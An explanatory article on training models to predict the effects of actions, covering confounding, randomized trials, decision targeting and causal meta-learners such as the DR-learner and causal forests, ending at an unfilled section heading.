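# Training Models to Predict the Effects of Actions, with Randomized Data as Ground Truth

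## How does predicting an outcome differ from predicting the effect of an action?

Predictive models learn from records of what happened. A hospital might use one to estimate which patients will die within a year, and a lender might use one to estimate which borrowers will default. People who use these models often have to decide what to do, and for that they need to estimate what each possible action would cause. Causal inference is the study of how to make such estimates, and it developed concurrently in several disciplines, including statistics, epidemiology, economics and computer science. Its central tool is the randomized trial, a study that randomly assigns an action to each participant. Online services run such trials on their users and call them A/B tests.

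*Data science is science's second chance to get causal inference right* (Hernán, Hsu and Healy, 2018) illustrates the difference with heart failure patients. An earlier hospital stay may help predict which of them will die, but nobody would suggest that doctors stop admitting people in order to save lives. *Statistics in the Age of AI* (2026) distinguishes the two tasks formally. A predictive model minimizes expected error on the cases it will be used for, while a causal analysis aims to estimate the average difference between outcomes under two actions, and success at one task does not establish success at the other.

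### One set of records, two predictions

Take 1,000 patients with the same disease, half of them severe cases and half mild. Doctors treat 80% of the severe cases and 20% of the mild ones, with these results:

| | Treated | Recovered | Untreated | Recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe (500) | 400 | 200 (50%) | 100 | 30 (30%) |
| Mild (500) | 100 | 90 (90%) | 400 | 320 (80%) |
| All (1,000) | 500 | 290 (58%) | 500 | 350 (70%) |

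Let A be the action (1 for treatment, 0 for none) and Y the outcome (1 for recovery, 0 otherwise). The observational prediction, E[Y | A=a], is the outcome we expect when we learn that a patient received action a. Here it is 58% for treatment and 70% for no treatment. A model whose only input is the treatment would learn to predict those two figures, and its predictions would be correct, because a randomly drawn file of a treated patient has a 58% chance of recording a recovery.

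The interventional prediction, E[Y | do(A=a)], is the outcome to expect if somebody imposes action a, regardless of what would otherwise have determined the action. *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* (Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues, 2020) describes the contrast as one between seeing and doing. The "do" means replacing the mechanism that normally sets the action with a fixed value and leaving every other mechanism unchanged. In the example, the replaced mechanism is the doctors' habit of treating the sicker patients.

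We assume for now that severity was the only factor affecting recovery that influenced the doctors' treatment decisions. The recovery rates within each severity group would then still hold if every patient got the same action. If all 1,000 patients were treated, 250 severe and 450 mild cases would recover, or 70%. If none were treated, 150 severe and 400 mild cases would recover, or 55%. Treatment therefore raises the recovery rate by 15 percentage points, even though the rate in the raw records is 12 points lower for treated patients than for untreated ones.

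Such reversals can arise wherever people act on a prognosis. The textbook *Causal Inference* (Hernán and Robins, 2020) gives a hypothetical example in which aspirin halves five-year mortality, yet people who take it die at one and a half times the rate of those who don't, because doctors prescribe it to high-risk patients. A physician who mistook the higher death rate for an effect of aspirin would wrongly withhold it.

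### Potential outcomes, and where the 27 points went

Statisticians define a treatment's effect using two potential outcomes for each patient: Y(1), the outcome with treatment, and Y(0), the outcome without it. The effect on that patient is Y(1) − Y(0). *Causal Inference* (Wang, Richardson and Robins, 2025), a review of the field's three main frameworks, traces potential outcomes to Jerzy Neyman's 1923 work on randomized experiments and Donald Rubin's 1974 extension of it to observational studies. At most one of the two outcomes can be observed, because nobody is seen both treated and untreated (Abecassis, Dumas and colleagues, *From Prediction to Prescription*, 2025). Wang and colleagues therefore describe causal inference as a missing-data problem.

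Average effects are easier to estimate than individual effects. The average effect, E[Y(1) − Y(0)], is the mean effect over a whole population, which is 15 points in the example. A conditional effect is the mean effect among units that share given features. In the example, it is 20 points for severe cases and 10 for mild ones. The do-notation and the potential-outcome notation are related by the identity E[Y | do(A=a)] = E[Y(a)].

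Severity is a confounder, a factor that influences both which action a patient gets and how the patient fares. One can measure what it does to the comparison by adding and subtracting a single term, the recovery rate that the treated patients would have had without treatment:

E[Y | A=1] − E[Y | A=0] = (E[Y(1) | A=1] − E[Y(0) | A=1]) + (E[Y(0) | A=1] − E[Y(0) | A=0])

The first bracket is the average effect among the patients who received treatment. Four in five of them are severe, so it is 0.8 × 20 + 0.2 × 10 = 18 points. The second bracket is the difference between the two groups' recovery rates if neither had been treated. The treated group's rate would have been 0.8 × 30 + 0.2 × 80 = 40%, against the 70% seen in the untreated group, so the difference is −30 points. The sum is −12 points. Treatment raised the treated patients' recovery rate by 18 points, but they still recovered less often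 than the untreated patients because they were sicker to begin with.

### Why more records of the same kind do not help

With 500 patients in each group, the observed difference of −12 points has a margin of error from chance of about 6 points either way. With a million patients in total, the margin shrinks to about a fifth of a point, but the estimate converges on −12 even though the effect is +15.

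A better algorithm does not help either if the files record only treatment and recovery, not severity. Suppose that at a second hospital all patients are alike and doctors assign the treatment by coin toss. The treatment is harmful there, since 58% of patients recover with it and 70% without it. The
files look exactly like those of the first hospital, with 290 recoveries among 500 treated patients and 350 among 500 untreated. Any procedure that uses only the files must therefore return the same answer for both hospitals, even though the treatment raises the recovery rate by 15 percentage points at the first and lowers it by 12 at the second.

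Bareinboim and colleagues prove that for almost all causal systems, in a precise measure-theoretic sense, observational data leave the effects of interventions undetermined, regardless of the amount of data or computation. Xia, Lee and colleagues (2021), in *The Causal-Neural Connection*, extend the theorem to neural networks. They construct a class of networks that can represent any system of causal mechanisms exactly, then show that training one to match the observational distribution perfectly still does not guarantee correct predictions about interventions, because many networks match that distribution equally well but predict different effects for the same action. *Towards Error Centric Intelligence I, Beyond Observational Learning* (2025) argues on the same grounds that even a very good learned representation of the world would not be sufficient by itself. Predicting the effects of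 interventions also requires an assumption about the causal structure or data from interventions.

The distinction hardly matters for some problems. Hernán and colleagues point out that an algorithm learning to play Go knows the rules, sees the whole board, and can play any number of games. Predicting outcomes is then enough to predict the effect of every move. But each game is an experiment the algorithm runs itself, and a hospital can't run unlimited experiments on its patients.

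### What random assignment does

If a fair coin instead decides who gets treatment, each group has about 250 severe and 250 mild cases. In the treated group, 125 severe and 225 mild cases recover, which is 350 out of 500, or 70%. In the untreated group, 75 severe and 200 mild cases recover, which is 275 out of 500, or 55%. The observational predictions now equal the interventional ones.

The proof takes three lines, and follows Hernán and Robins:

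1. E[Y | A=a] = E[Y(a) | A=a], because a patient who received action a displays the outcome that belongs to a.
2. E[Y(a) | A=a] = E[Y(a)], because chance picked the action, so the action carries no information about potential outcomes.
3. E[Y(a)] = E[Y | do(A=a)], by definition.

The second line of the proof relies on random assignment. Hernán and Robins compare a potential outcome to a person's genes: it is a fixed characteristic that exists before the coin lands, and the coin cannot depend on it. The *observed* outcome Y can depend on the coin, and will if the treatment has any effect. The proof does not mention severity. Random assignment balances even factors that nobody has measured or thought of, which is why Hernán and colleagues call it the best procedure for reducing the reliance on causal knowledge. A particular trial can still put too many severe cases on one side by chance, but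 that error shrinks as the trial grows.

The argument requires everyone to have the same probability of being assigned the action. If the 80% and 20% in the example came from a lottery weighted by severity, the table would record a randomized experiment, but comparing 58% with 70% would be just as misleading as before. Within each severity group, though, everyone would have the same chance, which is enough to recover the effect.

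### Adjusting for measured factors

Let L stand for the measured factors, here severity. If chance assigned the action within each level of L, the three-line proof holds level by level, and one averages the results over the population:

E[Y | do(A=a)] = Σ E[Y | A=a, L=l] × P(L=l), summed over the levels l

This gives 0.50 × 0.5 + 0.90 × 0.5 = 70% for treatment and 0.30 × 0.5 + 0.80 × 0.5 = 55% for no treatment. Adjustment changes only the weights, so the raw figure of 58% for treatment uses the same recovery rates, 50% and 90%, but weights them by 0.8 and 0.2, the mix of cases among the treated.

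An equivalent method weights each patient by one divided by the assignment probability, which is the chance the patient had of receiving the action they got. A treated severe case counts as 1/0.8 = 1.25 patients, and a treated mild case counts as 1/0.2 = 5. The 200 severe and 90 mild recoveries among the treated become 250 and 450, or 700 in a weighted population of 1,000. Among the untreated, the 30 severe and 320 mild recoveries become 30 × 5 + 320 × 1.25 = 550. The same weights are used in the losses for training predictors on partly randomized data.

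This arithmetic is the same whether a lottery or a doctor made the choice. Adjusting ordinary records therefore also gives the interventional prediction, if the records resemble a lottery of this kind. Three conditions have to hold.

*Consistency* means that the recorded outcome for a unit that received action a is its Y(a). This condition can fail when the action is vague. Hernán and Robins give the example of a man who gains 20 kilograms by his fortieth birthday. He might have a fatal heart attack if he gained the weight by giving up exercise, but not if he gained it by eating more, so "the outcome under a weight gain of 20 kilograms" has no single value. A patient's outcome must also not depend on what other patients receive, a requirement that fails for vaccines against infectious disease. Randomized trials need consistency too, though a written protocol makes it easier to meet.

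*Every action must be possible for every kind of unit.* If the doctors had treated all the severe cases, the records would contain no untreated severe patients, and one entry in the formula would have no data. A model might still fill in that entry by extrapolation. This is the condition that analysts can often check, by looking for combinations of features in which one action rarely or never occurs.

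There must be *no unmeasured confounders*, which means that within each level of L, the action must be independent of the potential outcomes. No data can confirm that it is, because the test would need the value of Y(a) for people who did not receive a. A third hospital has the same table as the first, including the severity column, but its treatment does nothing. Its doctors could tell which patients were robust and treated those. The 50% of treated severe cases who recovered would have recovered anyway, the recovery rate among untreated severe cases would have stayed at 30% with treatment, and the same is true of the mild cases. The overall recovery rate would be 64% whether everyone or no one was treated, but adjusting for severity still gives 70% if everyone is treated and 55% if no one is.

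Feuerriegel, Frauen and colleagues (2024) warn in *Causal machine learning for predicting treatment outcomes* that an unmeasured confounder can reverse the sign of an estimated effect. They recommend sensitivity analysis, which computes how strong a hidden confounder would have to be to explain the estimate away. A 1959 analysis of this kind showed that hidden confounding could not account for the link between smoking and cancer. This shows how large the bias could be only if someone knows the subject well enough to judge how strong a confounder could plausibly be. Another option is to use an instrument, if one exists. An instrument is a source of variation in the action that affects the outcome only through the action and shares no causes with the outcome.

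Adjusting for every variable in the database can introduce bias, because some of them may be consequences of the action. Hernán and colleagues give the standard example. Birthweight is associated with both maternal smoking and infant death, so an automatic procedure would select it as a confounder, but smoking itself lowers birthweight. Among low-birthweight babies, those whose mothers smoked die *less* often than the rest, a result known as the birthweight paradox. To avoid this bias, an analyst has to know the direction of causation, which can't be determined from associations in the data alone.

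### What a perfect trial leaves unknown

A trial of the treatment among severe cases would find 50% recovery with it and 30% without. These rates would fit a drug that causes 20 in every 100 patients to recover and harms nobody, but they would equally fit one that causes 50 to recover and prevents 30 others from recovering. Which is true depends on how Y(1) and Y(0) are related in the same person, and Wang and colleagues note that even randomized data cannot reveal this. Hernán and Robins give an example with 20 patients in which the average effect is zero, although the treatment causes six deaths and prevents six others.

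More detailed features give average effects for narrower groups, not effects for individuals. A study can measure the effect on one person by trying both actions on that person in turn, but only if the first action has no lasting effect and nothing else about the person changes in the meantime. This is impossible for an action like a heart transplant, which permanently changes the patient.

Trials also estimate the effect of *assignment*. If a third of the patients assigned to take a drug never take it, comparing the two groups measures the effect of being offered the drug in that setting, which may not be what a doctor wants to know.

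The average effect also depends on which patients are treated next. The average of 15 points applies to a population in which half the cases are severe. At a referral hospital where 90% of cases are severe, it would be 0.9 × 20 + 0.1 × 10 = 19 points, and at a clinic where 10% are, it would be 11 points. This reweighting assumes that the conditional effects of 20 and 10 points are the same everywhere. They may differ if another hospital's patients differ in some unrecorded way that alters the response, or if its staff deliver the treatment differently. Randomization within the original trial doesn't test for either possibility. Hernán and Robins regard the step from one population to another as an unverifiable assumption that rests on knowledge of the subject. They expect that most experts would apply the effects of cholesterol-lowering drugs in Europeans to Canadians, but that few would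 apply the health effects of an extra $100 of yearly household income in Niger to the Netherlands.

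## When does an accurate model lead to worse decisions?

Developers usually test a predictive model on held-out records, cases from the same source that they kept out of the training data. This test measures how well the model predicts outcomes under the decisions people were already making. It doesn't show what would happen if someone used the predictions to decide differently.

### Accurate predictions under the old policy

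*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes a mid-1990s research project that trained models to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit the high-risk patients and treat the rest at home. Neural networks were the most accurate, and on one dataset a network had an AUC of 0.86, against 0.77 for logistic regression. (AUC is the probability that a model gives a higher risk to a random patient who died than to a random patient who survived.) But another system, which produced rules that people could read, had learned that patients with a history of asthma were *less* likely to die.

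Asthmatic patients with pneumonia really did die at a lower rate than the general population, because hospitals usually sent them straight to intensive care and the treatment worked. Asthmatics also tend to notice breathing trouble early and seek help sooner, according to the AAAS talk abstract *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*. A hospital that relied on the model's prediction of low risk might have sent these patients home, where their risk would have been much higher than average.

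The model estimated E[Y | X=x], the death rate among patients with features x under the care they received. The admission decision depends on E[Y | do(A=home), X=x], the death rate if the hospital sent such patients home. Testing the model on held-out records could not reveal the mistake, because the asthmatics in those records had also gone to intensive care.

The researchers decided not to use the neural networks on patients. They knew ways to correct the asthma problem, but they could not tell what else the networks had learned. Perhaps pregnant women also received aggressive care and therefore looked safe to send home. Logistic regression had learned the asthma pattern too, but a researcher could find its weight on asthma and change it. Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues used data on 14,199 patients to train a model that lets people inspect each feature's contribution separately.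 It was more accurate than the other methods they compared, with an AUC of 0.857, and it again rated asthma as protective. It also gave lower risk scores to patients with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain, and the researchers suspected these scores had the same cause as the asthma result.

Inspecthe model can reveal a suspicious pattern, but correcting it requires medical knowledge, because the records contain little about asthmatics who weren't treated aggressively. Whether the model needs correcting depends on its use. In the slides for a later talk, *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, Caruana (2022) calls the uncorrected model a good one for health insurers, who want to know what will happen under usual care.

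An accurate model can mislead even without a confounder. *From algorithms to action* (van Amsterdam, de Jong and colleagues, 2024) discusses cancer models that predict survival from a tumor's characteristics and ignore treatment. In advanced lung cancer, for example, patients with fast-growing tumors die sooner, so a doctor who sees a short predicted survival might decide that palliative radiotherapy is not worthwhile, even though fast-growing tumors respond better to it.

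Suppose that every patient currently gets radiotherapy, and that those with fast-growing tumors live 6 months and those with slow-growing tumors live 12. A model trained on these records correctly predicts 6 and 12. Without radiotherapy, the patients would live 3 and 11 months, respectively. If doctors use these predictions to withhold radiotherapy from the patients with the worst prognosis, those patients each lose 3 months, whereas the others would have lost 1. Because every patient received radiotherapy, nothing confounds the records, but they also give the model no information about survival without it.

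Van Amsterdam and colleagues point out that a model like this one could satisfy every item on the American Joint Committee on Cancer's checklist for endorsing prognostic models. It would prove accurate on a new group of patients treated under the old policy. It could even look accurate after doctors started using it, because patients who no longer received radiotherapy would die early, as predicted. Van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend randomly choosing which groups of clinicians get access to the model and comparing their patients' outcomes with those of the other groups.

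Many decisions also involve more than two options, and a predicted outcome may not indicate which one to choose. *On the Actionability of Outcome Prediction* (Liu, Barocas and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a college that wants its students to return for a second year. Suppose students return only if they are prepared for calculus and have enough time to study. Half of all students lack preparation and half lack time, independently of each other. Of the students who will drop out, a third lack only preparation, a third lack only time, and a third lack both. If the college can afford only one remedy per student, either tutoring or financial aid, each would work for a third of these students. If a remedy costs 40% of what it is worth to keep a student, then even a perfect prediction of who will leave does not justify helping anyone. Tutoring would be justified for a student whom a test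 showed to lack only preparation, because it would certainly work for her.

Liu and colleagues prove, for a class of models with yes-or-no variables, that predicting the outcome is the most useful measurement for choosing actions only if a single action is decisive. But many schools, including Wisconsin's, use predictions of who will drop out to decide which students need attention.

### Choosing people by risk or by benefit

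When resources are limited, a common rule is to help the people with the highest predicted risk. Another is to help those with the largest predicted benefit (the largest estimated conditional effect). Risk can be predicted from ordinary records, but estimating benefit generally requires an experiment. Both rules pick the same people if the action reduces everyone's risk by the same proportion. For example, a drug that cuts risk by a quarter lowers a 20% risk by 5 percentage points and a 4% risk by only 1 point. In field experiments, however, the proportional reduction often differs from person to person.

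*Retention Futility* (2018), by the marketing researcher Eva Ascarza, used two experiments to compare targeting customers by their risk of leaving with targeting them by their sensitivity to an offer. A North American membership organization added a gift to some of its renewal letters, and a Middle Eastern wireless firm texted some customers an offer of extra credit. Ascarza used the randomized data from each experiment to model how customers with different histories responded. Targeting by sensitivity instead of risk lowered the rate of departures by 4.1 to 8.7 percentage points, according to the American Marketing Association's announcement, *Eva Ascarza Receives 2023 Weitz-Winer-O'Dell Award for Retention Futility*. In some instances, targeting the riskiest customers increased departures.

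An offer can drive customers away by prompting them to reconsider a service they would otherwise have kept. This might explain the result of another field experiment, reported in *The Perils of Proactive Churn Prevention Using Plan Recommendations*. A company advised some customers to switch to cheaper pricing plans, and 10% of them left over the next three months, compared with 6% of the customers who got no advice.

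Athey, Keleher and Spiess (2023), in *Machine Learning Who to Nudge*, analyze reminders to renew applications for federal student aid. In 2017, a trial randomly assigned half of 25,167 community college students in New York to receive extra emails and texts. The reminders raised the share who applied by the deadline from 37% to 43%. A larger trial in 2018 raised it from 38% to 50%. The authors then used the 2017 data to estimate what would have happened if the colleges had reminded only half the students, chosen in various ways:

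| Students reminded | Share of the full benefit |
|---|---|
| Half least likely to apply without a reminder | Less than a third |
| Random half | Half |
| Half with the largest effects estimated by a causal forest | 68% |
| Half with the largest effects estimated from predicted application rates | About 75% |

Choosing the students who seemed to need text reminders most was considerably worse than choosing at random. Athey and colleagues suggest that reminders do little for students who are unlikely to apply and work best on those already close to applying.

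A causal forest repeatedly splits people into groups whose average effects differ as much as possible, then combines the results of many such splits. Its estimates were noisy here. A simpler method performed best. It predicted each student's chance of applying without a reminder, then assumed that the reminder multiplies everyone's odds by the same factor. If that factor were 1.5, a reminder would raise a 5% chance to about 7%, a 50% chance to 60%, and a 95% chance to just under 97%. The method therefore gives priority to students with a middling chance of applying. Even this method needed the experiment, because ordinary records contained no information about the factor or whether the assumption fitted.

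*Machine-learning-based high-benefit approach versus conventional high-risk approach in blood pressure management* (Inoue, Athey and Tsugawa, 2023) studied 10,672 participants in two trials that randomly assigned people to a systolic blood pressure target below 120 or below 140. It used a causal forest to estimate how much the stricter target would reduce each person's cardiovascular risk. According to the summary in *The High-benefit Approach* (Inoue, 2025), the stricter target reduced risk by 1.65 percentage points (95% confidence interval 0.36 to 2.84) among people with a pressure of at least 130, whom the conventional rule selects, and by 9.36 points (8.33 to 10.44) among those with a positive estimated benefit. Selecting people by a cardiovascular risk score instead of blood pressure gave similar results. UCLA reported that a substantial number of people without hypertension benefited.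 These figures are averages over the people each rule selects, so they don't establish which rule would prevent more illness in total, which also depends on how many people each rule treats.

### Where predicted outcomes chose well

Choosing people by their predicted outcomes can still work well. In the student-aid data, when the colleges could remind a large share of students, reminding those most likely to apply did better than using the causal forest to choose. But nobody could have known before the experiment that this rule would work and that reminding those least likely to apply would fail.

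*Causal Decision Making and Causal Effect Estimation Are Not the Same* (Fernández-Loría and Provost, 2021) collects cases from business. In one, a telecommunications firm used a model that predicted which customers would leave, and an A/B test found that this increased the rate at which likely leavers topped up their accounts by more than 50%. The paper also compares two models on data from Criteo, an advertising company that had randomly shown ads to 85% of nearly 14 million users. One model predicted the effect of an ad on purchases, and the other predicted purchases without any ad. The second model was trained on only the 15% of users who had seen no ad, yet targeting people by its predictions produced at least as many purchases as targeting by the first model's, at every level of spending.

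The explanation is partly statistical. An effect is a difference between two outcomes, so a small effect can be hard to distinguish from noise even when the outcome is easy to predict. If people with high predicted outcomes also tend to have large effects, ranking them by predicted outcome can work better than ranking them by predicted effect. This pattern does not hold for sick people who benefit little from a treatment, or for customers who have already decided to leave.

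### Does a good decision need an accurate effect?

Fernández-Loría and Provost argue that even confounded estimates of effects can be good enough for making decisions. A decision depends only on whether the effect exceeds some threshold, such as the cost of acting, and a badly wrong estimate can still fall on the correct side of that threshold.

Suppose a store can send customers an offer that costs $2. The offer would raise earnings by $5 from one customer and by $1 from another, so the store should send it only to the first. Using its confounded records, the store estimates these effects at $9 and $1.50. The first estimate is $4 too high, but both lead to the right decision. A small experiment might give estimates of $4 and $2.50, which are closer overall, but the store would then also send the offer to the second customer and lose $1.

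Bias can also reverse the choice. If the estimates from the records had been $1.50 for the first customer and $3 for the second, both decisions would be wrong, even though both errors would be smaller than the harmless $4 error.

Fernández-Loría and Provost (2025), in *Observational vs. Experimental Data When Making Automated Decisions Using Machine Learning*, work out when the trade is worthwhile. They assume that estimates vary from sample to sample along a normal curve. The chance of a wrong decision is then the part of the curve on the wrong side of the threshold. For the customer with a true effect of $5, it might look like this:

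| Source of the estimate | Average estimate | Standard deviation | Chance of wrongly withholding the offer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small experiment | $5 | $3 | 16% |
| Many records, effect overstated | $9 | $1 | Almost 0 |
| Many records, effect somewhat understated | $3.50 | $1 | 7% |
| Many records, effect badly understated | $1.50 | $1 | 69% |

More records of the same kind would push the 7% toward zero and the 69% toward 100%. The general condition for the records to beat an unbiased experiment is

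b/m < 1 − √γ

Here b is the true effect minus the average estimate from the records, m is the true effect minus the threshold, and γ is the variance of the estimate from the records divided by the variance of the experimental one. In the example, m is 3 and γ is 1/9, so the records lead to better decisions as long as they understate the effect by less than $2. If they overstate it, b is negative, and they still lead to better decisions whenever their variance is no larger than the experiment's. For someone who should not get the offer, the risk comes from overstating the effect.

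The paper tests this on 7,700 simulated datasets from a 2016 causal inference competition, after adding hidden confounding. The observational models were trained on 4,000 cases each, and the experimental models on 250 to 4,000. The observational models often chose at least as well as the experimental ones when the experiment was small and the bias moderate. When both had the same amount of data and the bias was large enough to cancel the average effect, the observational models did so in only 1.2% of datasets.

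Experiments also lead to worse outcomes for some participants, who get the wrong action by chance. When the bias was half the size of the average effect, the benefits of the typical experiment on 4,000 people outweighed this harm only if about 120,000 more people awaited a decision. That figure excludes datasets where the experiment brought no improvement and the few where the observational model did worse than random choice. The simulation added the same bias to everyone's estimated effect, which preserves the ranking of people, but real confounding may change that ranking.

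The authors also created confounding in the Criteo data by removing some users. Using the best predictor of website visits, they dropped the lowest-scoring 10% of users who had seen the ad and the highest-scoring 10% of those who hadn't, then deleted that predictor from the data. This raised the ad's apparent effect on visits from 1.03 to 4.08 percentage points. A model trained on the roughly 6.3 million remaining users still overstated the average effect, and one trained on 50,000 users from the original experiment estimated it better. But the model trained on confounded data was generally better at choosing whom to show the ad, except when the budget covered only a small fraction of users. The confounding was favorable because the model's estimated effects were largest for the users most likely to have seen the ad.

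Confounded data are therefore a reasonable choice when they greatly outnumber the experimental data and the bias leaves most people on the correct side of the threshold. If the budget is fixed, biased estimates are good enough as long as they rank people correctly. A store that overstates every effect by $3 will still pick the right one of two customers if it can afford only one offer, but it will send offers to both if it targets everyone whose estimated effect exceeds $2. Anyone who needs the size of the effect, for instance to decide whether a program is worth its cost, needs an unbiased estimate.

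The argument does not justify using the pneumonia model, because its error made it wrong about whether to admit asthmatics. Fernández-Loría and Provost propose some checks for people who have no experimental data, such as whether the measured features that predict who gets the action also predict larger effects, but they warn that passing these checks guarantees nothing. A modest experiment is more informative. Comparing two finished models usually takes much less randomized data than training a good model of effects, and Fernández-Loría and Provost used the same 50,000 users to show that their confounded model chose better.

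## How is a predictor trained when some of the data are randomized?

Patient files record whether each patient recovered, so a model can learn to predict recovery directly from them. They don't record the treatment's effect on each patient, because no file holds both of a patient's potential outcomes. Comparing similar people who received different treatments in an experiment helps only up to a point. *Causal Foundation Models* (Stith, Rahmani and Cresswell, 2026) explains that such people become rarer as the description of each person gets more detailed. Training therefore relies on substitutes, such as a label that is wrong for every individual but right on average. Randomized data make such labels easy to construct because the probability of being assigned each treatment is known.

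### A label that is right on average

Let e be the probability that a patient with features X receives the treatment. Take the quantity AY/e, which equals Y/e for treated patients and 0 for everyone else. Among patients with features x, a fraction e contribute Y(1)/e on average and the rest contribute nothing. Chance picked the treated ones, so their average Y(1) matches that of the whole group, and the mean of AY/e is e × E[Y(1) | X=x]/e = E[Y(1) | X=x]. In the same way, (1 − A)Y/(1 − e) averages to E[Y(0) | X=x]. This is the weighting applied to the hospital records in the first example, and statisticians call it inverse-probability weighting. Subtracting the second quantity from the first gives the transformed outcome:

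Z = AY/e − (1 − A)Y/(1 − e) = Y × (A − e)/(e(1 − e))

*Removing Hidden Confounding by Experimental Grounding* (Kallus, Puli and Shalit, 2018) proves that the mean of Z among units with features x equals their conditional effect. A model minimizes squared error by predicting the mean label for each x, so any ordinary regression method trained to predict Z will learn conditional effects given enough data.

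In a hypothetical trial of 1,000 patients with e = 0.5, 70% of the treated and 55% of the untreated recover. The label is 2 for the 350 treated patients who recovered, −2 for the 275 untreated patients who recovered, and 0 for the other 375. The average label is (700 − 550)/1,000 = 0.15, which is the treatment's 15-point effect on recovery.

No patient's label is close to the effect of 0.15. The labels have a standard deviation of 1.57, about ten times the effect, so their average over a subgroup of 100 patients has a standard error of 0.16. The noise grows when one action is rare. If only a tenth of patients received the treatment, each treated recovery would count as 10. The noise also depends on the level of the outcome, regardless of the effect. For test scores of around 500, with half the students treated, the labels would be about 1,000 and −1,000 even if the treatment changed scores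 by only 5.

The same weights can train a predictor of the outcome under one action. To predict Y(1), one fits a model to the treated patients, with each patient's squared error multiplied by 1/e. The weighting matters when the assignment probability depended on something that the model doesn't use as an input. In the hospital records, a model that doesn't use severity would predict 58% recovery under treatment without the weights, and the correct 70% with them. Developers also use these weights to learn from the logs of deployed systems, provided the system chose its actions with known probabilities.

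### Separate models for each arm

A more obvious approach, the T-learner, uses no special labels. It trains one model to predict outcomes in the treated arm of the trial and another to predict outcomes in the untreated arm, each by minimizing squared error. The estimated effect is the difference between their predictions. *From Observational Data to Clinical Recommendations* (Gutman, Sheiba and colleagues, 2025) discusses this method alongside the even simpler S-learner, which fits a single model to everyone with the treatment as one more input. The single model can use all the data to learn what the arms have in common, but it may largely ignore the treatment and so estimate effects that are too close to zero.

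Separate models work well when both arms are large and treatment substantially changes how the outcome depends on the features. They do badly when one arm is small. Suppose a treatment raises everyone's chance of recovery by 10 points, from 80% to 90% for the youngest patients and from 40% to 50% for the oldest. With 5,000 untreated patients, the model for that arm learns the decline with age. With only 50 treated patients, the other model might detect no pattern and predict 70% for everyone. The estimated effect would range from −10 points for the youngest to +30 for the oldest, even though each model is reasonable given its data.

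The X-learner is meant for such cases. For each treated patient, it subtracts the untreated model's prediction from the actual outcome, and for each untreated patient, it subtracts the actual outcome from the treated model's prediction. It fits one effect model to each set of differences, then averages the two models' estimates, usually with weights based on the assignment probability. In the example, the differences for the 50 treated patients would average about 10 points at every age, and the model fit to them would get most of the weight in the final estimate.

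### The doubly robust label and the R-learner

Outcome predictions can also reduce the noise in the transformed outcome. Let m₁(X) and m₀(X) be predictions of the outcome with and without treatment. The doubly robust label starts from the predicted effect and adds a weighted correction for the error in whichever prediction can be checked:

m₁(X) − m₀(X) + (A/e)(Y − m₁(X)) − ((1 − A)/(1 − e))(Y − m₀(X))

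Jung and Yang (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Data Fusion for Treatment Effect Estimation*, show that when e is known, this label averages to the conditional effect for *any* fixed predictions, however bad. Good predictions only make it less noisy. For the trial above, the labels would be:

| | Patients | Transformed outcome | Doubly robust, predictions 70% and 55% | Doubly robust, predictions 58% and 70% |
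|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treated, recovered | 350 | 2 | 0.75 | 0.72 |
| Treated, not recovered | 150 | 0 | −1.25 | −1.28 |
| Untreated, recovered | 275 | −2 | −0.75 | −0.72 |
| Untreated, not recovered | 225 | 0 | 1.25 | 1.28 |
| Average | | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| Standard deviation | | 1.57 | 0.96 | 0.96 |

The last column uses the recovery rates from the confounded hospital records in the first example. Those rates wrongly make the treatment look harmful, but the labels still average 0.15 and are much less noisy than the transformed outcome.

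The DR-learner fits a regression to these labels by minimizing squared error. The outcome predictions used in a patient's label have to come from a model trained on other patients, because a model trained on that patient's outcome will partly reproduce its noise. A common solution is to split the data into parts, use some to train the prediction model and the others to build the labels, and then rotate the roles. In ordinary records, the assignment probabilities must be estimated too. The method is called "doubly robust" because the label then averages to the right value if either the assignment probabilities or the outcome predictions are right, assuming no unmeasured confounders.

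The R-learner changes the loss instead of the label. Let m(X) be the expected outcome for patients with features X, averaged over treated and untreated. In the trial it is 62.5%. Treated patients do better than this by (1 − e) times the effect, or 7.5 points, and untreated patients do worse by e times the effect, also 7.5 points. Both cases fit the expression (A − e)τ(X), where τ is the conditional effect, so the R-learner looks for the function τ that minimizes

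Σ [(Y − m(X)) − (A − e)τ(X)]²

If everyone has a 50% chance of treatment and m is the average of m₁ and m₀, the R-learner is equivalent to regression on the doubly robust labels. The methods differ when the chances are unequal. For a patient with a 2% chance who is treated, the doubly robust label multiplies the prediction error by 50. The R-learner gives patients with a 2% chance about a thirteenth of the weight of patients with a 50% chance, so it tends to be more stable when some probabilities are extreme. But if the model for τ is too simple to fit all patients well, it will fit best for those whose assignment was most balanced, who might not be the patients the decisions are about.

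### Causal forests

A causal forest, the method that estimated the effects of student-aid reminders and blood pressure targets in the studies above, builds many decision trees. For each tree, the algorithm takes a random subset of the participants and divides it in half. It uses the first half to choose the splits. At each step it considers possible splits, such as whether a participant is over 60, and keeps the one that maximizes n₁n₂(τ₁ − τ₂)², where n₁ and n₂ are the sizes of the resulting groups and τ₁ and τ₂ are their estimated average effects. This roughly minimizes the squared error of the estimated effects. The algorithm then uses the second half to estimate the effects in the final groups, so that a split chosen because of chance differences in the first half doesn't exaggerate the difference in effects.

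To estimate the effect for a new patient, the forest weights each trial participant by how often the two fall in the same final group. It then solves the R-learner's problem with those weights, using a single number for τ. Forests work well when effects change abruptly or depend on combinations of features, and they provide confidence intervals. But they need a lot of data because each group contains few people. In Kallus and colleagues' experiments on school data, described below, causal forests were consistently less accurate than random forests or linear regression, even with access to the entire dataset.

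No learner is best in every setting. Stith and colleagues compared carefully tuned learners on a benchmark that combined real people's features from a job-training study with simulated outcomes. Fitting a separate model for each arm had the best average rank for conditional effects, and the DR-learner had the worst. Feuerriegel and colleagues recommend simple models such as linear regression for small samples and flexible ones only for large samples.

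Even large trials may be too small to predict individualized effects. *Testing Effect Homogeneity and Confounding in High-Dimensional Experimental and Observational Studies* (Armendariz and Huber, 2026) cites Chen and colleagues' (2025) analysis of two large trials. Individualized effects estimated with a wide range of machine learning methods failed to replicate, both between the training and test data and between the trials. Confounding can't explain this, because both trials were randomized.

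### A small trial beside a large body of records

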